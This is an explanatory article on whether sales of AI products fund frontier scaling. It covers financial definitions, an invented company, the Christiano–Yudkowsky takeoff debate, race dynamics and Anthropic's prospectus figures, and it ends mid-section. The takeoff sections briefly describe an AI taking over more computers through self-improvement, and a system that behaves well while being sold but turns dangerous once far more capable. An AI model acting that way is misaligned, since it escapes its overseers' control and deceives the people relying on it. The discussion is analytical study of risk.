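# How Revenue From AI Products Shapes Funding for Frontier Scaling

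## How frontier AI developers earn and spend money

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies improve their models largely through frontier scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute"), data and research effort for each generation than for the last. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes this as continual growth in two inputs, compute and labour.

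Developers sell intermediate products, such as chat subscriptions, coding assistants and paid access to models for other companies' software, before they finish their final system. People disagree about whether these sales have paid for further scaling, or at least attracted the investors and lenders who paid for it. They also disagree about whether selling every generation of models makes progress more gradual and easier to watch, or speeds it up and sets companies racing. In these debates, people often mean different things by "revenue", "profit" and "gradual", so the terms need some care.

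### What developers sell

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its release. At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token reply cost the customer 4.5 cents.

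Subscribers to a chat product pay a flat monthly fee instead, so the developer profits more from those who use it less. Most users of chat products pay nothing. About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in 2025, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese-language summary of Epoch AI's research on how Chinese developers make money. The developer still has to run the model for the other 95%. Advertising can recover some of that cost. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, earned about a fifth of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from advertisements in its companion app Talkie.

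Coding agents are programs that use a model to read, edit and run code, then try again. Each step uses tokens, so one task can involve far more paid usage than a chat. AI developers sell agents by subscription and by usage, and businesses buy them, along with chat and API access, under enterprise plans. How secure this income is depends on the contract terms. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer who pays by usage can spend less the next month without breaking any agreement, which matters more to a lender than to a shareholder.

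A developer can also license a model outright, as OpenAI did in September 2020 when it agreed to let Microsoft use GPT-3, its large language model, in Microsoft's own products. Companies with other businesses can also earn money from models indirectly, through those businesses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists cloud services and advertising among the ways Chinese developers earn money from models. In such cases, part of a model's revenue may appear in another division's accounts.

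A developer usually offers the same model through all its channels. Anthropic offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet through free, individual, team and enterprise plans, its own API, and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. Assigning the cost of training to any one product is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

The main products date from 2020 or later. OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 on June 11, 2020, at first only to selected users (OpenAI, 2020), and later described it as its first commercial product. On June 29, 2021, Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, previewed Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model (GitHub, 2021). It began charging individuals $10 a month for Copilot on June 21, 2022 (GitHub, 2022). ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). Anthropic introduced its coding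 agent, Claude Code, as a limited preview on February 24, 2025.

### What developers buy

Epoch AI sorts developers' spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Most of the other compute is inference compute, which runs models for users, so its cost rises and falls with use. R&D compute is used for experiments, generating training data and training runs, including the final runs of released models. Managers have to decide how much to spend on it well before any sales that may result, and customers might not notice a cut for months.

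The same chips can often be used for both research and serving customers, so a popular product leaves less capacity for research unless the company can rent more. Developers seldom publish how much goes to each. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending on inference compute from press reports of its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It treated the rest of the revenue as spending on inference compute, so an error in the reported margin would also make the estimate wrong.

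Developers buy much of their compute through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity. They often cannot cancel these contracts, so a company may be committed to a large part of next year's spending before it knows next year's sales.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Recognised revenue is the sales a company records in a given period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company receives all the cash that month but recognises $100 of revenue each month for the year.

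Run-rate revenue is recent sales extrapolated to a full year, and companies choose their own formula. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that relies on one unnamed person and is quoted in Willison (2026). In a growing company, the run rate is well above recognised revenue. For example, if monthly sales rise by $2 million each month, from $10 million in January to $32 million in December, recognised revenue for the year is $252 million, while the December run rate is $384 million.

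Sales through cloud platforms also make developers' revenues harder to compare. If a customer pays $100 for tokens on such a platform and the platform keeps $20, the developer may book either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Its profit in dollars is the same either way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its own share, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both used the same method.

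Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI developers is mainly inference compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives 60–80% as typical for software companies, which spend little to serve each additional user. AI developers, by contrast, pay for compute on every request. Any developer with a free product must also decide whether to count the cost of serving free users as a direct cost. If a developer has $100 in revenue and spends $40 serving paying customers and $20 serving free users, its margin is 60% if it treats the $20 as marketing and 40% if it treats it as a direct cost. A reader's comment on the newsletter Obsolete quotes a passage saying that OpenAI includes free users in its direct costs and Anthropic does not, but the comment gives no source for the passage, so this is weak evidence.

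Operating profit is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including inference compute, R&D compute, salaries and marketing. It excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments, which can be much larger than the operating profit itself. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported a very large loss for a half-year in which its cash flow was positive. The loss came from revaluing notes it had issued to investors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

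Cash flow is the money a company receives minus the money it pays out. Cash from operations comes from customers and goes to suppliers and staff. Cash from financing, or outside capital, comes from investors and lenders. A company's bank balance combines both, so it doesn't show how much came from each.

Compute coverage is revenue divided by all compute spending in the same period. A company with coverage slightly above 1 takes in more revenue than it spends on compute, but it may still lose money because it also has to pay salaries, which the ratio leaves out.

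### An invented company

Northfield is an imaginary developer with one year of accounts.

| Northfield's year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | 10 |
| Inference compute | −5 |
| **Gross profit** | **5** |
| R&D compute | −8 |
| Staff and other costs (including 1 of pay in shares) | −3 |
| **Operating loss** | **−6** |
| Pay in shares, which uses no cash | +1 |
| Customers' advance payments for next year | +1 |
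| **Cash from operations** | **−4** |
| New shares sold to investors | +15 |
| **Change in cash** | **+11** |

Northfield has a gross margin of 50%, an operating loss of $6 billion and $11 billion more in the bank than a year ago. A journalist could write an accurate headline about each figure, and the three would seem to contradict one another. If December's sales were $1.5 billion, a fourth headline could report revenue of $18 billion by multiplying that month by 12. None of these figures would include the compute commitment of, say, $40 billion that Northfield signed in November for capacity it has yet to receive.

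Its compute coverage is 10 divided by 13, or 0.77. Gross margin alone does not settle that figure, because the size of the research programme matters as much. If *m* is the gross margin, *r* is R&D compute divided by inference compute, and inference is the only direct cost, then

compute coverage = 1 / ((1 − *m*) × (1 + *r*)).

Coverage reaches 1 when *r* equals *m* / (1 − *m*). At a 50% margin, sales pay for as much R&D compute as inference compute, and at a 70% margin they pay for 2.3 times as much. Northfield spends 1.6 times as much on R&D compute as on inference, and its coverage is below 1.

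The LessWrong page *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* adds growth to the 50% case. Suppose a company will need three times as much compute next year, will again use half of it to serve customers, and wants to spend that same amount on research now. Research alone would then take one and a half times all the compute the company has today. On this reasoning, a developer can sell every token at a good margin and still need outside capital while it grows that fast. The loss comes from the rate of growth and would shrink if growth slowed and prices held. Prices might not hold, however, because a developer that stops improving its models may lose its customers to one that keeps improving.

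### Three claims about sales and scaling

People who write that revenue funds AI progress may be making any of three claims.

In the simplest account, AI developers fund scaling directly from sales, spending what customers pay, minus the cost of serving them, on the next round of research and training. When OpenAI launched its API, it said that commercialisation "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts", though "helps" could mean a very small share. *Revenue per megawatt*, by the investor Tunguz, quotes a stronger claim by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a developer turning $10 of inference into $50 of revenue can spend all the profit on training.

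Another claim is that sales help developers raise money from investors, who see revenue growing, expect more, and buy shares or lend against the expected revenue. Customers may then pay for only a small part of research directly, even though research spending would have been much smaller without them.

The third is that a rich parent company, a government, or investors who care mainly about what AI might do in ten years would have paid for the same training runs even without a product on sale.

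Writers often group revenue with investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes the growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute to "revenue and funding". You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings revenue, revenue brings compute, and compute brings better AI. The loop also includes the investments that revenue motivates. These descriptions are fair, but they don't show how much would change if sales stopped.

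Suppose a court bars Northfield from selling anything. It loses $5 billion of gross profit and $1 billion of advance payments, a total of $6 billion in cash. If investors would still have put in the same $15 billion, sales contributed only that $6 billion to its funding. If investors came only because of the sales, Northfield loses $21 billion and probably most of its research programme. If investors would have put in an extra $6 billion to replace the lost cash, research continues as before, with investors paying for what sales would have funded.

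Nobody can run that experiment on a real company, but some observations approximate it. Revenue pays directly for R&D compute only if the cash from customers, after inference, salaries and other running costs, covers that compute as it grows, and research continues at its planned pace when outside money becomes scarce. A single year with compute coverage above 1 is weaker evidence, because the company may still depend on investors for the next, larger step.

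If revenue helps AI developers raise money by persuading investors and lenders, outside funding should follow sales. Lenders would ask for signed customer contracts, share prices would fall when revenue disappoints, and funding rounds would shrink after a bad quarter. But a better model tends to raise both revenue and investors' hopes, which makes it hard to tell which of the two investors are responding to. Cases where the two diverge, such as when a strong model sells badly, would help separate them.

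If scaling would have been funded without revenue from AI products, developers with little or nothing to sell should be able to raise similar sums and train models of similar size to those with large sales. This comparison can mislead, since an investor may back a company without products because another company's sales have shown that a market exists. Funding that arrived before anyone had large AI revenues is better evidence, but the sums were smaller, and investors who would risk $1 billion before seeing such revenues might not risk $100 billion.

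### Takeoff and its speed, continuity and visibility

The question about pace concerns takeoff, the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI far more capable than people. When writers call a takeoff gradual or abrupt, they often treat properties that can vary separately as one.

The speed of a takeoff is how long it takes. One can measure it by the calendar time between two levels of ability, or by economic effect, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano does when he defines a slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Continuity is whether capability rises in small steps or leaps past the earlier trend. A takeoff could be fast and continuous, with a modest improvement every week for a year, or slow and discontinuous, with one great leap in the middle of a decade of little change. The second case would give society as much time as a decade of smooth progress, but no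 intermediate systems to learn from.

A developer's visibility, meaning how much outsiders can tell about the level its models have reached, depends on what it releases and how soon. If a company improved its models smoothly for two years without showing any of them, outsiders would see a sudden jump on the day of release. Products can narrow this gap between what staff and outsiders see. OpenAI's stated reasons for launching its API in 2020 included earning money and seeing what problems arise when people use such systems in the real world.

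Sales figures give outsiders some evidence of AI progress, but it is imprecise. You and Bye treat revenue growth as a sign that AI has become more useful, and attribute it to both progress, meaning better models, and diffusion, meaning more people using existing models. They argue that if progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while. Revenue can also jump when a product crosses a threshold of usefulness. GPT-3 was a niche product, but revenue multiplied after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An outsider with only the sales figures could mistake that jump for an equally large advance in the underlying technology, and could miss a real advance in a model that the developer kept for its own researchers.

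## Arguments that saleable products make progress gradual or fast

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued more than two years before OpenAI opened its API that useful and profitable AI systems would spread through the economy well before anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks such a system could arrive with little commercial warning. He debated much the same question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in blog posts that make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. All three expect AI to change the world enormously, but they disagree about what people will see, and what companies will be selling, shortly beforehand.

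### The argument from profit

Christiano's reasoning, with the part about investment that he added later, goes like this:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one.
2. The less capable system will already be worth a great deal, because it can do most of the same work.
3. Customers will adopt it fast enough for its developer to collect much of that value.
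4. Profits, and the hope of more, will draw in money and researchers, who will use up the easy improvements.
5. When the extremely capable system becomes possible, a whole industry will therefore be close behind whoever builds it, and no large gap can stay open.

He argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then half that sum should have been enough six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. Whoever paid for the earlier system would have had six months of "absurd profits".

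The investment step comes mainly from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the essay. Christiano said that a newcomer can make a great leap in a neglected field, where nobody has yet made the easy improvements, but not in a crowded one. He put AI research spending at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. When Yudkowsky asked whether that money would come from current profits or from hope, Christiano answered "largely in hopes of future profit", though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions as well. In his account, then, products increase funding more by raising investors' expectations than by bringing in cash.

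Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At the time of the debate, world output was growing by 3–4% a year, which doubles it about every twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, notes that he expects much faster change than any mainstream view does.

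An AI that nobody uses adds nothing to world output, so a takeoff can be slow by this definition only if people use intermediate systems on a vast scale. For any given date at which the most powerful systems arrive, a slow takeoff also means that AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems have already changed it. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today.

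Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff but still gives a fast one about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Is a slightly weaker system nearly as valuable?

Yudkowsky grants that a slightly weaker system will always come before a stronger one, even if only by an hour, but he denies that it must be worth nearly as much. He points out that nobody ran a company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, or a cryptocurrency that did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin.

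*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942, to show how a small change can have a huge effect. The crucial number in a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. Over 10,000 rounds, a population of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to almost nothing if *k* is 0.999 but grows to about 22 million if *k* is 1.001. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. He had calculated in advance which layer of uranium bricks would take *k* past 1, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can yet do the same for AI.

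For AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement a system gains from each unit of improvement it reinvests in itself. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement slows to a stop. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If it is far above 1, the first system past the threshold soon surpasses everything else by a wide margin, perhaps by rewriting its own software and taking over more computers. A system just short of the threshold might still sell well, but investors could learn little from its sales about the next system.

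The reactor illustrates what a threshold is, but Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence has one comes from human evolution. Chimpanzee brains share most of their design with human brains, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select either species for usefulness, so a large change in usefulness could arrive as a side effect. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so if general reasoning helps at all, he argues, they will build a slow, expensive and mediocre version of it as soon as they can and improve it from there.

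Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small design change can greatly widen ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. A participant in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes probably existed, but asks why human developers would fail to find them. Commercial pressure makes an oversight less likely, since a company with paying users has good reason to try any inexpensive change that might improve its model. For developers to miss such a change, it would have to look unhelpful at first. Yudkowsky allows that a method might bring no great gain on the tasks people currently care about, but improve much faster than its rivals on tasks that few people measure.

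The two also disagree about recent AI history. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, broke the trend in its field although most of its techniques were already familiar. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a later conversation, Christiano says Yudkowsky overestimates the jump. He thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where the best programs had come from individuals, and won't happen once large laboratories are already competing. A fair test would therefore be a jump in a field where a large laboratory had already tried hard. Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss one candidate, EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view for an area in which DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But Christiano's argument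 is about systems that are worth a lot of money, and a research result can break a trend without being saleable.

On self-improvement, Christiano replies that weaker forms would appear well before explosive ones. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another system should have been able to do the same in a month, and it would have done so first. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a fast but continuous path to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski even though it has no sudden steps.

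### Will customers adopt it in time?

Yudkowsky also argues that law and bureaucracy, more than a lack of ingenuity, now limit much of the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but companies need years to get permission to sell it. Cheaper ways to build houses do little good where building them is illegal. An AI that translates perfectly would remove only one of many barriers to trade and hiring across borders. He therefore expects world output to stay close to its old trend until an AI system is powerful enough to ignore the rules. In his example, a company has technology that could drive a car safely, but the same technology ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale.

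Christiano thinks the whole world is unlikely to bar AI from industry. He says places that allow it could use AI to help make things such as solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. AI could also earn a great deal without entering every industry. He thought technology companies could bring in a few hundred billion dollars of AI revenue a year, mostly by redirecting money they already spend on research. He also expects deployment delays to shrink gradually, with some systems that take an intermediate time to deploy arriving after today's slow deployments and before the very fast ones of the future.

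The objection is weakest for the products that frontier developers sell most. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants or artificial companions. Neither needs the kind of approval a vaccine does. But success in those markets would not by itself produce Christiano's slow takeoff. An industry with $100 billion in annual sales is about a thousandth of the world economy. Adoption could easily be fast enough to impress investors and fund much research, but far too slow to double world output in four years.

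Sales can also understate what a technology is worth. Yudkowsky noted that if several companies sell similar coding tools, competition may hold down their income while the tools create far more value for programmers. Revenue could then stay flat even as the tools become more capable.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AI products failing to sell. He accepts that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, but he thinks the more dangerous system would still follow and the sales would have made nobody safer.

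### Could a project do without customers?

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another, and to sell nothing except a few minor patents. It would keep every improvement for its own tool developers until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

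Hanson's own answer drew on Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and he foresaw what many of them would look like decades ahead. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. On this view, customers contribute knowledge as well as money, so a company that sells nothing gets neither from them.

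Hanson also wrote that the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens when earlier wins bring more resources or when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and narrows when information leaks, when everyone works to shared standards, and when firms buy from one another. He imagined AI developers that have "real customers", mostly share an architecture, and improve by accumulating content. The whole sector might then grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

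Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently strong discovery would remove the reason to sell. Most inventions are like a novel, which earns its author far more when sold to hundreds of thousands of readers than when kept as a single copy. But suppose a discovery lets its owner improve its own AI within days, and each improvement speeds the next. A developer that expects to control a large part of the world economy by keeping the discovery secret would turn down a billion dollars for it. A seven-day lead, which means little in an ordinary market, might then be decisive. The argument depends on how large and how fast the return on internal use is. If the return is modest, the developer does better to sell access and buy more computers with the proceeds.

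James Miller, who contributed to the 2008 debate, thought that many companies and rich people would finance the first human-level AI for the prestige, even at a large loss. He calculated that a group with $300 million could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware if it needed the machines for only a thousand hours and rented them at off-peak times. He expected governments to spend trillions once success looked possible. These backers would have funded scaling without any product on sale, although the governments would act only after someone had shown what AI can do, and a successful product is one way to show it.

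Christiano doubts that a strange prototype could overtake an industry that has already invested trillions. Yudkowsky replies that investors tend to fund the obvious approaches. He points to the Wright brothers' flyer and the first atomic bomb, which came from small parts of much larger fields, and says someone might spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He thinks powerful AI could come from the approaches at the center of the commercial boom, but sees no reason to assume it will. A small, secretive group could take the decisive step if it is mainly an insight, but would need customers or a very patient backer if it mainly requires huge amounts of compute.

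Christiano said that his expectations would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in the field's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument depends on investment arriving early and steadily enough for competitors to use up the easy gains before the stakes become enormous. If a hit product suddenly attracted ten times as much capital, it could open up the gap that he expects the pursuit of profit to close.

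### Early release and the compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff from there is slow or fast. It said many people at the company thought the safest combination was soon and slow. An early start would probably make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle chips, that could later allow a sudden jump. A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by trial and error.

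One argument for gradual progress is that developers who build and release each system as soon as they can will keep the jumps in capability small. Products help because they put each new ability to use immediately and their revenue funds the next step. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips today and will have 1,000 in four years, and someone discovers how to build an AI that can do a researcher's job and needs 50 units to run. If the discovery comes today, the world can run two copies, and their number will grow only as fast as factories make chips. If it comes in four years, twenty copies could run on the first day.

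Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse, or are unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day start doing so. An industry that sells every model it trains is unlikely to leave that ability unused.

However, sales also pay for chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that a company cannot use the scarcity of compute as a reason to hurry while working to make compute abundant. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. In the example above, at the original growth rate, the stock of chips would reach about 320 units after two years, enough for six copies. If booming sales bring the 1,000 units forward to that date, a discovery made then starts with twenty copies, and the world has had two years less to prepare.

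A successful product increases the compute a developer uses for inference, which the developer could move to research. A developer that uses half its compute to serve customers could double its research compute by turning them away. It would lose their revenue and break its contracts, which is normally reason enough not to, but a company that believed it was days from an overwhelming lead might accept those losses. A defender of early release could fairly answer that, in ordinary use, chips that serve customers are not an overhang because they aren't idle.

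*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for starting early. It concludes that the argument is better than this difficulty suggests, and stronger than first expected. The argument still needs evidence that early products use up spare capacity faster than the money they attract creates more.

### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers how carefully developers work, rather than how fast AI improves. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety precautions. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

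The temptation is easy to see in a simpler game with invented numbers. Northfield and one rival each choose to be careful or hasty. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it wins nine times out of ten. A careful winner is always safe, but a hasty winner causes a disaster one time in five. Each company values its own safe victory at 100, the rival's safe victory at 20 and a disaster at 0. Northfield's average results are:

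| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Northfield is careful** | 60 | 24 |
| **Northfield is hasty** | 74 | 48 |

Northfield does better by being hasty whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. Each ends up with 48 when both could have had 60, and the world faces a 20% risk of disaster that neither company wanted.

In *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks affects the outcome more than skill does. The invented game illustrates one reason, which is that a team can gain more from haste when it has more rivals. With five careful teams, each wins a fifth of the time and gets 36 on average. If one becomes hasty and wins 70% of the time, its average rises to 62, a gain of 26, compared with 14 when there were only two teams. Enmity between teams can also increase the danger, because the more a team dislikes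 the idea of a rival winning, the more risk it will accept to prevent it.

In the paper's model, the overall danger increases as the teams know more about each other, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that finds itself far ahead has time for more tests, but a team that learns a rival is only a week behind has a reason to skip a two-week test that it would otherwise have run.

The teams in this model compete for a single prize at the end. Real developers also earn money along the way, which could change the result in several ways. If the runner-up can still sell a good product, coming second is less of a loss. In the invented game, once the rival's safe victory is worth more than 55 to Northfield, Northfield does better by staying careful as long as the rival does. A market with room for several suppliers could therefore make developers more cautious, if they expect it to survive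 the arrival of the most powerful system.

Revenue also encourages haste. Visible profits attract new teams. Every release helps the public follow progress, but it also shows competitors how far a developer has got, and that information raises the danger in the model. Revenue may also buy the leader more compute and widen its lead, which could let it slow down or could drive the others to take bigger risks.

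Customers might demand safety. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, argued that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Companies won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes their files. But this pressure only covers failures that customers can notice and that occur before the race ends. Customers would still buy a system that behaves well in every paid task and becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable.

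### What each side expects to see

Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for forecasts that could count for or against their views before it was too late to matter, but they had trouble finding any. Yudkowsky wrote that both of them extrapolate present trends for the near future, and that his own story looks like business as usual until the world ends abruptly. Christiano predicts steady growth in AI sales, but Yudkowsky can accept it too. Christiano answered that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for foreseeing events. In the predictions that did emerge, Christiano said what he expects, while Yudkowsky mostly said what would not surprise him.

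| What to watch | Christiano expects | Yudkowsky allows |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from coding assistants | A quick rise to some level below $10 million a year, then a doubling every year | Five years of stagnation, or a huge leap within two years |
| Products earning $100 billion a year | Growth from smaller products, not a sudden appearance | No such product before the decisive system, because of regulation |
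| World output | Very likely a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe | Growth close to trend until the end |
| AI research | Gradual automation, with the field speeding up as it goes | A decisive prototype that earlier systems did little to help build |
| Origin of the decisive system | The middle of an industry already earning trillions | A neglected side branch with little investment |

The forecast for coding assistants concerned Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. A product that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled its revenue every year would earn $320 million in 2026. Far higher revenue would contradict Christiano's numbers, though it could still have grown smoothly. A sudden jump would be hard to interpret, because he expected usefulness to rise smoothly overall, but in steps whose size depends on when a company releases a model. The two never agreed on how to score a bet about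 it.

Growth in world output would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky thought 10% growth in one year would be hard to reach, and said that if AI clearly caused it, events would look much more like Christiano's account. A rebound from a recession or pandemic would not count. However, this evidence may come very late.

Automation of AI research can be observed sooner, and so far people and machines share the work. In September 2026, OpenAI said that agents had taken over much of the technical troubleshooting for its researchers, while people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Christiano expects a long period of partial automation like this. A system that went from minor assistance to running the research itself in a single step would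 support Yudkowsky's view.

The arguments about early release and racing can be tested in other ways. If frequent releases prevent an overhang, the largest jumps in ability should follow periods when developers held models back or left compute idle. If sales add to the overhang, the compute that developers could divert to a new discovery should grow with their revenue. If the race model describes real companies, they should cut safety testing when a release shows that a rival has caught up, and cut it less in markets where the runner-up still earns good revenue.

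## What company accounts show about sales and compute costs

Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks to tell whether customers were paying for frontier scaling. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures still come from testimony, documents for investors and people who have seen those documents.

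### Anthropic's sales and its compute bill

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the prospectus. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, more than ten times its revenue, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI. Most of the later figures in the table come from *Anthropic*, a Sacra company profile that restates the amended prospectus.

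| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | ≈ 1.8 | ≈ 0.2 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | ≈ 7.3 | ≈ 0.62 |
| First quarter 2025 | 0.38 | ≈ 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Second quarter 2025 | ≈ 0.79 | ≈ 1.39 | ≈ 0.57 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1.38 | ≈ 2.05 | ≈ 0.68 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | ≈ 2.04 | ≈ 2.96 | 0.69 |
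| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | ≈ 3.4 | ≈ 1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | ≈ 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

The sign ≈ marks a calculated figure. The quarterly compute figures for 2025 combine revenue with ratios and growth rates from several accounts of the prospectus. Parekh, for example, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The first three quarters of 2025 add up to $4.38 billion, which matches the nine-month total in Sacra's profile. The fourth quarter is slightly less certain because Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the ratio both as 0.69 and as 67 cents of sales per dollar of compute in the same sentence. The 2024 figure is only an interpolation, which assumes that compute spending grew at the same rate in 2024 as in 2025.

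In 2023, Anthropic's revenue equaled 9% of its compute spending, so sales could have covered at most that share even if the company had had no other costs. Its compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year, by You's estimate. Revenue grew about elevenfold a year over the same period, rising to well above 100% of compute spending.

Most of the change happened between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when revenue multiplied by 2.3 while the compute bill rose by about 15%. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic does not seem to have foreseen how much it would sell. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that early in 2026 the company projected at most $18 billion of revenue for the year. It earned $33 billion in the first nine months. A company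 that orders compute to suit one forecast and then sells far more will be short of machines, so its coverage will be very high for a while.

The third quarter supports that reading. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only $1.25 of extra revenue. About half of the quarter's compute bill, $5 billion, was for short-term contracts. Such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals, according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's lower prices also cost it about $600 million of revenue compared with the second quarter. Coverage of 2.08 was therefore probably a temporary high, and 1.72 may be closer to Anthropic's coverage when it can get the compute it wants, though it paid unusually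 high prices for some of that compute.

### What the coverage ratio includes

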